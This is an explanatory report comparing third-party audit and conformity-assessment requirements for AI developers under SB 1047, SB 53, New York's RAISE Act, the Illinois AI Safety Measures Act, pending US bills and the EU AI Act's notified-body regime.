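# Third-party audit requirements in AI legislation: SB 1047, the EU AI Act and after

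## SB 1047's audit duty, and the audits dropped from SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a company has met stated requirements and writes a report. Since 2024, several legislatures have tried to impose such audits on AI developers, mainly the few companies that train the largest general-purpose models, known as frontier models. The American bills are about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Large developers have already committed to writing safety rules and testing their models against them. An audit lets an outsider check whether a company follows those rules.

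California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required audits, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 lawmakers in California and New York wrote audit requirements into SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then removed them before the final votes. Illinois enacted an audit mandate in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires outside checks for certain high-risk systems, and a voluntary code under the act provides for outside testing of the most capable models.

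### Audits, external evaluations and compute thresholds

Outside testing of this kind is an external evaluation, in which people who do not work for the developer test a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Suppose a company's safety rules commit it to test how much help each new model gives with pathogens, and to hold back any model that scores above a certain level. External evaluators would run the test themselves and report the score. An auditor would check whether the company complied with its rules, by looking at whether it ran the test, what the score was and what it did about the result. A company with weak rules can therefore pass an audit even if its model is dangerous, and a model can do well in an evaluation even if its developer broke its own rules.

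The American bills cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) in total, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a set of machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of that maximum.

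Compute is an attractive threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody first has to agree on how to measure danger. But it is only a proxy for danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed SB 1047, points out that as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute. It also quotes expert advice to use such thresholds, if at all, as an easy first filter for companies that may deserve a closer look.

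### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill passed both houses in late August 2024. Section 22603(e) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains the audit duty, and the Illinois law reuses much of that section's wording.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers would calculate this cost themselves from average market prices for cloud computing. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

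SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The auditor would have had access to any unredacted material needed for the audit. The report, signed by the lead auditor, would have included a detailed assessment of the developer's steps to comply, any instances of noncompliance, and recommendations for improvement. It would also have assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority.

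The developer then had to publish the report and send it to the state's Attorney General. It could black out passages only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could demand the full version, which the bill exempted from California's public records law. The developer had to keep the full version for as long as the model remained available, plus five years.

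The duty was demanding because the auditor had to check compliance with all of section 22603. Much of that section concerned things an auditor can verify from documents, such as whether the developer had a written safety and security protocol (the bill's name for a developer's own rules on catastrophic risk), could shut the model down, and had recorded its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. But the section also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harm", and it banned the release of a model if such a risk existed. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

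An auditor who found every document in order would therefore still have had to decide whether the release itself was lawful, which depended on a hard judgement about whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. The California Legislature listed considerations to help courts assess reasonable care, such as whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models, but it gave auditors no such list. It expressly granted auditors access to "materials" but not to the model, so they might have had to judge the model's dangers mostly from the developer's own test records.

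The timetable was also odd, because audits would have begun on January 1, 2026, a year before the Government Operations Agency's deadline for issuing binding rules on them. The rules were meant to ensure the integrity and independence of auditing, and they needed the approval of a Board of Frontier Models that did not yet exist. The audit clause also cites the wrong subdivision for these rules, the one on compute thresholds. For up to a year, auditors would have had little guidance beyond the bill's phrase "best practices for auditors". The bill set no qualifications for auditors and did not define independence.

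A bad audit report would have had no automatic consequence under SB 1047. The developer would not have had to withdraw the model or carry out the auditor's recommendations. The Attorney General could have sued over a violation, but the large penalties applied only if it had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Those penalties were up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the bill's $100 million threshold. For other violations found by an audit, the Attorney General's main remedy would have been a court order.

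The Attorney General could also sue an auditor who broke the audit provisions intentionally or recklessly, and penalties for related violations could total up to $10 million. The smaller sums are less clear because of drafting mistakes. The $50,000 cap on the penalty for a first violation applied only to section 22604, which deals with computing clusters. Any later violation could bring a penalty of up to $100,000. The drafters also made auditors liable under one paragraph without proof of intent or recklessness, but they cited paragraph (6), on publishing the report, which is the developer's job. They presumably meant paragraph (7), which forbids auditors to knowingly make a material misrepresentation. The mistake would probably have mattered little, since a knowing misrepresentation is an intentional violation anyway.

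*SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier version of the bill, under which a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. That requirement would not have started until 2028. By August the legislature had moved the start two years earlier, dropped the accreditation, and replaced the auditor's approval before release with a yearly retrospective audit.

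### The veto and the objections

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced long passages of his veto message, and audits are not among the reasons he gives there. He objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or involved critical decisions or sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He also called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, which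 is at least compatible with outside checks.

Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, had opposed the bill. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended it, arguing that the requirements were not onerous because they reached only models with more than $100 million in computing costs, and because the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The committee also denied that the bill set up a licensing regime. That denial fits the August text much better than the June text, which from 2028 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor.

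The more specific objection to audits was that there were hardly any auditors to hire. Commenters raised it in March 2025, when California was already working on a replacement for SB 1047. They described the market for outside assessment as immature, citing a lack of standards, an underdeveloped science of measurement, and the difficulty outsiders have in getting any access to models. The objection would have applied strongly to SB 1047, which left about sixteen months between its passage and the first audits.

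### SB 53: audits from 2030, then none

The comments responded to a draft by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom had convened after the veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In its final report of June 2025, the group called third-party risk assessment "essential". It argued that publishing what developers know has limited value because developers alone do not fully understand the risks of their models, and that outsiders could bring far more people, more varied backgrounds and independence to the work.

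These are mostly arguments for external evaluation. Thousands of people can probe a model for weaknesses, but checking whether one company followed its protocol doesn't require that many. The group also distinguished third parties from contractors whom the developer pays, and it valued freedom from "commercial and contractual entanglement". An auditor whom the developer selects and pays doesn't have that freedom. The group did recommend third-party verification as a way for companies to show that they follow best practices, so its report gives audits some support, though less than a reader of the later legislative debate might think.

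Wiener's new bill, SB 53, did not require audits at first. It required developers to publish their safety protocols and risk assessment results. A supporting letter from one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, listed four working group recommendations that the bill carried out, which did not include third-party assessment. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement, with Wiener's agreement. The committee compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. It answered the objection that the audit market was too young by arguing that governments can rightly help create markets that serve the public, and that a legal duty to buy audits would do so. It set the first audits for 2030 to give the market time to develop.

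The July design was much more modest than SB 1047's. It covered developers that had passed 10^26 operations and had annual revenue above $100 million. Once a year, an independent auditor would have reported on whether the company had substantially complied with its own protocol, and on anywhere the protocol was too vague to tell. Checking for vagueness was clever because a company that writes its own rules can make them hard to break by making them unclear. The auditor would not have had to judge whether a model was safe to release, since SB 53 contained no ban on release. The audit team would have needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in model safety, whereas SB 1047 had left auditors' qualifications open.

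Fewer people would have seen the audit results. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the Attorney General would have received a "high-level summary" within 30 days. The public would have received only anonymised, aggregated information in a yearly state report. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a penalty of at most $10,000.

The audit amendment to Wiener's bill lasted less than two months. Amendments of September 5, 2025 removed the audits "to address opposition concerns", according to a second committee analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of September 11. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and other trade associations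 wanted further amendments. The developer Anthropic supported the bill. Newsom signed SB 53 later that month.

### The RAISE Act: audits until June 2025

New York's bill started out closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, copied the Californian audit clause almost word for word. It required a yearly independent audit, access to unredacted material for the auditor, and a report with the same four contents, published with redactions. It also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the auditor would again have had to judge safety. A company's first audit would have been due as soon as the act took effect, or 90 days after the company first qualified as a large developer. Unlike SB 1047, the bill provided for no state rules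 on auditing and no separate penalties for auditors. But the developer's own penalties did not depend on harm, so a bad audit could have led to a fine more directly than under SB 1047.

The New York State Senate removed the audit duty from the RAISE Act on June 9, 2025, in the second of two rounds of amendment listed in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025), a record of the bill's progress. The first round, on June 3, had kept the duty but made the state's homeland security division, instead of the Attorney General, the first recipient of the report. The copy of the June 9 version in AGORA, a database of AI laws, confirms the removal (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). That version also dropped a requirement that protocols be specific enough for a third party to check whether the company had followed them. Both houses passed it on June 12.

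In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued for audits, calling them arguably the most significant difference between the RAISE Act and SB 53. It took New York's vote as a sign of how important auditing might be. But the committee was citing the June 3 version of the RAISE Act, and the New York legislature had since deleted the audit requirement and passed the bill without it, so this part of the argument was mistaken.

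Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments replaced its entire text in March 2026. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows SB 53. It does not restore the audit requirement, and it also drops the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

### What remains in both laws

Both laws now place their fullest duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its own written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to judge whether its safeguards work. When the company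 releases a new model, it must also publish a summary that includes the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

Both duties concern external evaluation, but neither requires a company to arrange one. A developer that involved no outside evaluators in a release could apparently meet the second duty by reporting that there were none. The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose how much access outside assessors got before release and for how long, whether the assessors were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public and the government. The September amendments replaced these details with the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement.

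The duties still have some force because a company must comply with its own framework. If it promises in that framework to have outsiders test every major model, it must do so. In New York, the penalty for breaking the promise is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The company can also change the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days. Neither law provides for an outside body to check compliance. In New York, that job falls to the Attorney General and to a new office, funded by fees on the developers, in the Department of Financial Services, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

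Gounardes has since tried to restore the audits. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which he introduced in May, would require large frontier developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year. The verifier would check whether the company complied with its framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk match the findings. It would also point out where the framework is too vague. Here, too, audits would start before the detailed rules exist, since the state would have until July 2028 to set up accreditation, and only accredited verifiers could do the work from 2029. But from the start, neither side could hold a financial stake in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary.

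## The Illinois audit mandate and the supply of auditors

Unlike California and New York, Illinois kept its audit requirement in the final law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Much of it resembles SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. Section 10(d) adds a yearly third-party audit, starting on January 1, 2028.

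### Which developers need an auditor

The audit duty depends on two thresholds, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Alder and Birch are imaginary developers that each had $2 billion in revenue last year. Alder has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so it must hire an auditor. Birch's largest model took only 6 × 10^25 operations, so Birch is not a frontier developer and the act places no duties on it.

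Cedar has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but had revenue of only $300 million, so it needs neither an audit nor a framework. It must still publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties in section 25 apply only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen if Cedar broke these rules. The revenue test counts affiliates, so Cedar would also need an auditor if a company with $10 billion in revenue bought it.

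Training after the original run counts towards the total. If Birch used another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning for its existing model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and Birch would become a large frontier developer. Its audit duty would begin 90 days after that or on January 1, 2028, whichever came later. The definition is less clear about a company that slightly modifies somebody else's model. If the original developer's training counts, such a company could cross the threshold with very little computing of its own. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for this case, but the Illinois act does not.

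A single model that used more than 10^26 operations is enough to make a company a frontier developer. This matters because developers can now build leading models with less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The EU's threshold for its most capable category of models is ten times lower.

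Anthropic would be exempt from the audit only if none of its models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that some were. But the act requires a framework only for *frontier models*, meaning those above that threshold. An audited company could therefore have a highly capable model that its framework need not cover and its auditor need not examine. The act also doesn't specify how long a company remains a frontier developer after training its last model above the threshold.

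### What the auditor does

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting or cybersecurity firm could presumably qualify by working with such specialists, if it had done so before.

Under the Illinois act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. This improves on SB 1047, which did not define independence, but the act does not define "financial interest". It also does not expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting to the company it audits or from auditing the same company every year, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

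The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. For security, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, sign confidentiality terms, and accept limits on taking notes and on copying or keeping material. These conditions make sense for documents that might help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but they could also leave an auditor with little evidence to support a finding that the developer disputes. Like SB 1047, the act mentions materials but does not expressly give the auditor access to the model itself.

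The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and any recommendations for improvement
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
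- the method used and the kind of information reviewed.

The lead auditor must sign the audit report. SB 1047 would have required auditors to report any instance of noncompliance, while the words "substantially" and "material" give Illinois auditors more room to leave out small breaches. But unlike SB 1047, Illinois requires auditors to describe their method and disclose their conflicts of interest, which should help outsiders judge how thorough an audit was.

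Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a high-level summary. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For Alder, the first penalty would be at most 0.05 percent of its yearly revenue. An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty itself, but a developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties. An auditor who documents such a breach therefore gives the Attorney General, who alone can sue, much of the evidence needed to do so.

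### Limits of the Illinois audit

The auditor checks compliance only with section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, regular summaries to the state about risks from models the company uses internally, the ban on misleading statements, and the rules on redaction. The audit does not cover the section 15 duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours or the section 20 whistleblower protections. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor could check whether the company followed its own procedure, but has no duty to check whether it told the state about an incident on time.

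Under section 10, auditors will mostly check a company against rules it wrote itself. The act requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous and the security of unreleased models, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. If Alder's framework promises "appropriate testing" before release, its auditor could hardly find a violation unless Alder did no testing at all. Unlike the July 2025 version of SB 53 and New York's pending S. 10373, the Illinois act does not require auditors to point out passages too vague to check. As in California and New York, a company can also weaken its framework if it publishes and justifies the change.

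The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor a firmer standard to apply. If a company announced that its model posed no serious biological risk while its internal tests suggested otherwise, the auditor would have grounds to report a deviation even if the framework were vague. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an auditor would need some technical judgement to apply that exemption.

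Illinois officials who ask for an audit report get it "with redactions", so they may never see the full version. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General demand the full report. The Illinois act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. Developers may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and must explain the redactions as far as they safely can. The following year's auditor would be best placed to check those explanations.

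No agency is responsible for writing audit rules, accrediting auditors or reviewing their work. The act also contains no penalty for careless or dishonest auditors, whereas SB 1047 and the July 2025 version of SB 53 both included penalties for auditors. The Illinois legislature has regulated the choice of auditor but left the quality of the audit mostly to the auditor and the client.

A developer may be able to follow federal rules instead. Under section 17, the state must identify federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet several conditions, one of which is that they require independent audits at least equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow those rules complies with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The federal audits must cover reporting of critical safety incidents, even though the Illinois audit does not.

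### Who could do the audits

Developers covered by the Illinois act have about eighteen months between its signing and the first audits, only slightly more than SB 1047 would have allowed. In that time they need to find auditors in a field with few established firms. Illinois does not license or train auditors, though California has begun to.

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the state recognises to assess AI systems against set standards. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The two legislators had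 agreed in June to amend the bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 in California requires developers to hire an auditor, although StateScoop refers to the state's "new audit requirements". Verification under SB 813 is voluntary. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and an early version analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) set minimum standards for audits required by other state laws. California has no law requiring audits of frontier models. Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a study.

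Developers in Illinois may also have to choose their first auditors before they can consult the register in California's new system. A digest of SB 813 published by CalMatters, which predates the final text, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to act on selecting and regulating verification organisations. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the register need not be fully running until January 1, 2029. Later, a place in the register could serve as evidence of the competence that Illinois requires, although the Illinois act does not mention the register.

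The lack of agreed standards, which commenters raised in California in 2025, is also a problem for Illinois. The "generally accepted auditing standards" that financial auditors use to check company accounts offer little help in deciding whether a developer properly tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, treats standards for third-party assessment as a longer-term matter that should develop alongside the science of evaluation. Its members have an interest in avoiding rigid rules, but the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, describes similar problems. It lists quality, skills and access to information among the difficulties facing the assurance market.

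The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, supports outside assessment in principle but is wary of how governments might set it up. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement among experts on which risks matter most.

That difficulty affects external evaluators more than auditors in Illinois, who can establish that a company skipped a promised test without having a perfect test of their own. Firms that audit accounts or computer security are also used to checking internal controls. The lack of standards matters more when a company ran a test and the auditor has to decide whether it was good enough to fulfil the promise. Competent auditors might disagree about that, and the act provides no way to settle it.

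Supporters of mandates reply, as the California Assembly's privacy committee did in 2025, that standards and auditors will appear once companies have to pay for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how a private auditing profession might use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. This is a larger job than in Illinois, where auditors need only check compliance with section 10.

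A mandate would create demand for audits, but it wouldn't guarantee good ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says that a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It also warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Illinois mandate is open to both criticisms. Auditors may never look at a capable model below the compute threshold, and a company with a vague framework could use a clean report as evidence that it is safe.

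Many existing AI assessors are small organisations that risk relying financially on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Only a few companies are likely to need an Illinois audit, so losing one client could be serious for a specialist firm. The ban on results-based pay doesn't remove the pressure to keep clients happy. Larger firms with other business could resist that pressure more easily, but they would probably have less expertise in frontier models.

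Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor that might enter this market. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about a White House AI deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is a fair one for Illinois, where nobody audits the auditors.

California is still deciding how much to regulate AI auditors. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. The group would also consider whether developers of the most powerful systems should have evaluators embedded in their companies. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

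*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and relies on government bodies to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues defend this as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. One contributor to the report has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that competition for qualified people will be strong.

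### Bills that would go further

A federal audit mandate would remove some duplication that separate state laws could create. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed that provision in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, but OpenAI backed only parts of the bill. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

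Federal law could also end the Illinois audits. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject, which is known as preemption. Section 17 of the Illinois act accepts a federal regime only if its audits are at least equivalent, but that condition does not bind Congress, which could preempt the Illinois audit and require a weaker one or none. A federal law without preemption could leave both audits in place, and developers could use section 17 to avoid duplicate work if the federal audit were at least equivalent.

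California lawmakers introduced the ASSURE Act in December 2026. The bill would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). It would also let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The bill has not become law.

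Auditors based inside a company could notice a problem while a model was still in training, whereas a yearly auditor in Illinois might find it months after release. The early warning could prevent harm if the state used its power to halt training. But auditors who work alongside a company's staff every day may also adopt the company's views, so rules about who pays them, who can dismiss them and who they report to would matter even more than in Illinois.

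Another Californian bill from December, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply outside checks to a narrower subject, AI that improves itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker want to limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can spend on it. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that those developers would also have to produce monthly safety reports and have them independently verified. Each verifier would check twelve reports a year, compared with one audit a year in Illinois, and would need to know how a company divides its computing power as well as the commitments in its safety documents.

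## Conformity assessment and notified bodies under the EU AI Act

Illinois will have auditors check a company once a year, whereas the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires checks on individual products before they reach the market. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including for data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Before selling such a system, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must show that the system meets these requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. Some providers may carry out the assessment themselves, which is known as internal control. Others need a notified body, a usually private organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. General-purpose models fall under separate rules that do not involve notified bodies.

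These requirements are not compulsory yet. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027.

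### When a provider needs an outside assessor

Article 43 specifies who does the conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas of use listed in Annex III, including education, employment and border control, providers assess their own systems under a procedure called internal control.

The provider of a tool that screens job applicants does its own conformity assessment under Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets the act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows a compliant system, and that the way it developed the tool and plans to monitor it matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Nobody outside the company checks the tool before employers start using it, although a national market surveillance authority can investigate later.

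A provider can also conclude that its tool is not high-risk, for instance because it only sorts applications by date, but it must document and register that conclusion. Tools that profile people never qualify for this exemption, so it shouldn't help a company whose software scores candidates.

Biometrics is the exception among the eight areas. Take a system that picks out banned fans by matching faces in a stadium crowd against a list. Whether its provider needs a notified body depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give companies a presumption of compliance once the European Commission has published a reference to them. A provider that has fully applied such standards can choose between internal control and a notified body. Under the four conditions in the European Commission's *Article 43*, it must use a notified body if:

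- no harmonised standards exist, and neither do common specifications (substitute rules that the Commission can issue)
- it has applied a standard only in part or not at all
- common specifications exist in place of standards, but it has not applied them
- the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body checks only the restricted part.

If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority, normally the national data protection regulator, takes the notified body's place. This applies only when the provider goes through outside assessment. A company that had fully applied the standards could assess a police face-identification system itself.

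The third example is software that looks for tumours in scans. EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs a diagnosis, and that requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. Before the software is sold, the provider follows the device procedure, and the notified body, which is independent of the provider, checks that the software meets the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment.

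Some product laws, such as the rules for toys, let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by fully applying harmonised standards. The omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. It also moves machinery out of Article 43, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

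### What a notified body does

Annex VII describes the full procedure for biometric systems. The stadium company would apply to a notified body with documentation on the system and on the company's quality management, and declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body.

The notified body first assesses the quality management system, which includes the company's procedures for design, testing, data handling and risk management. This step most resembles an Illinois audit, except that the notified body applies the requirements in Article 17 of the act instead of the company's own rules.

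The notified body then examines the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. For the stadium system, it could check whether the test images included enough people of different ages and skin colours to support the company's accuracy figures.

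Access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), is harder to get. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance and then make a reasoned request. Neither SB 1047 nor the Illinois act expressly gives auditors this much access.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products. If the system fails, the body must explain why. If the training data was at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A provider that needs a certificate cannot lawfully sell the system without one, so a refusal has a direct consequence that an unfavorable audit in Illinois does not.

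After certification, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system, though Annex VII does not set how often. It can visit the places where the provider designs and tests its AI systems, and can retest a certified system. If a certified AI system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not fix it in time, the body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

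The provider must also report planned changes that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or start a new assessment, which the act requires after any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, the resulting changes do not count as substantial if the provider described them in its original documentation.

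The public sees little of a notified body's assessment. The body sends its audit reports to the provider, and the act does not require anyone to publish them. The body must tell its national authority about the certificates it issues, refuses or withdraws. It must also tell other notified bodies about refusals, which should make it harder for a rejected provider to find a more lenient assessor.

### Who chooses and pays the notified body

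The provider normally does both. It can approach any body designated for its type of system, and it pays the fees.

Article 31 is meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, apart from systems the body needs for its own work. The body may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement, a restriction the Illinois act lacks. It must also have enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data.

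In the EU, national authorities designate and monitor notified bodies and can withdraw their designation. A body that breaks the independence rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But Article 31, like the Illinois act, does not require companies to change assessors after a few years, so notified bodies are still under pressure to keep clients happy.

The omnibus takes the choice of assessor away from the providers of some AI systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can take it away if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly. Having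 the Commission choose the body should reduce the pressure to please clients, but at present it would mainly affect biometric systems, because most other Annex III uses need no outside assessor.

### Few notified bodies and late standards

The act's rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but member states have been slow to use them. In March 2026, the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first body accredited to assess biometric AI under the act. Two weeks later, the British standards and certification company BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation covering remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The Dutch accreditation council granted both. Accreditation is evidence of a body's competence, but the body cannot issue certificates until a member state has designated it and notified the Commission.

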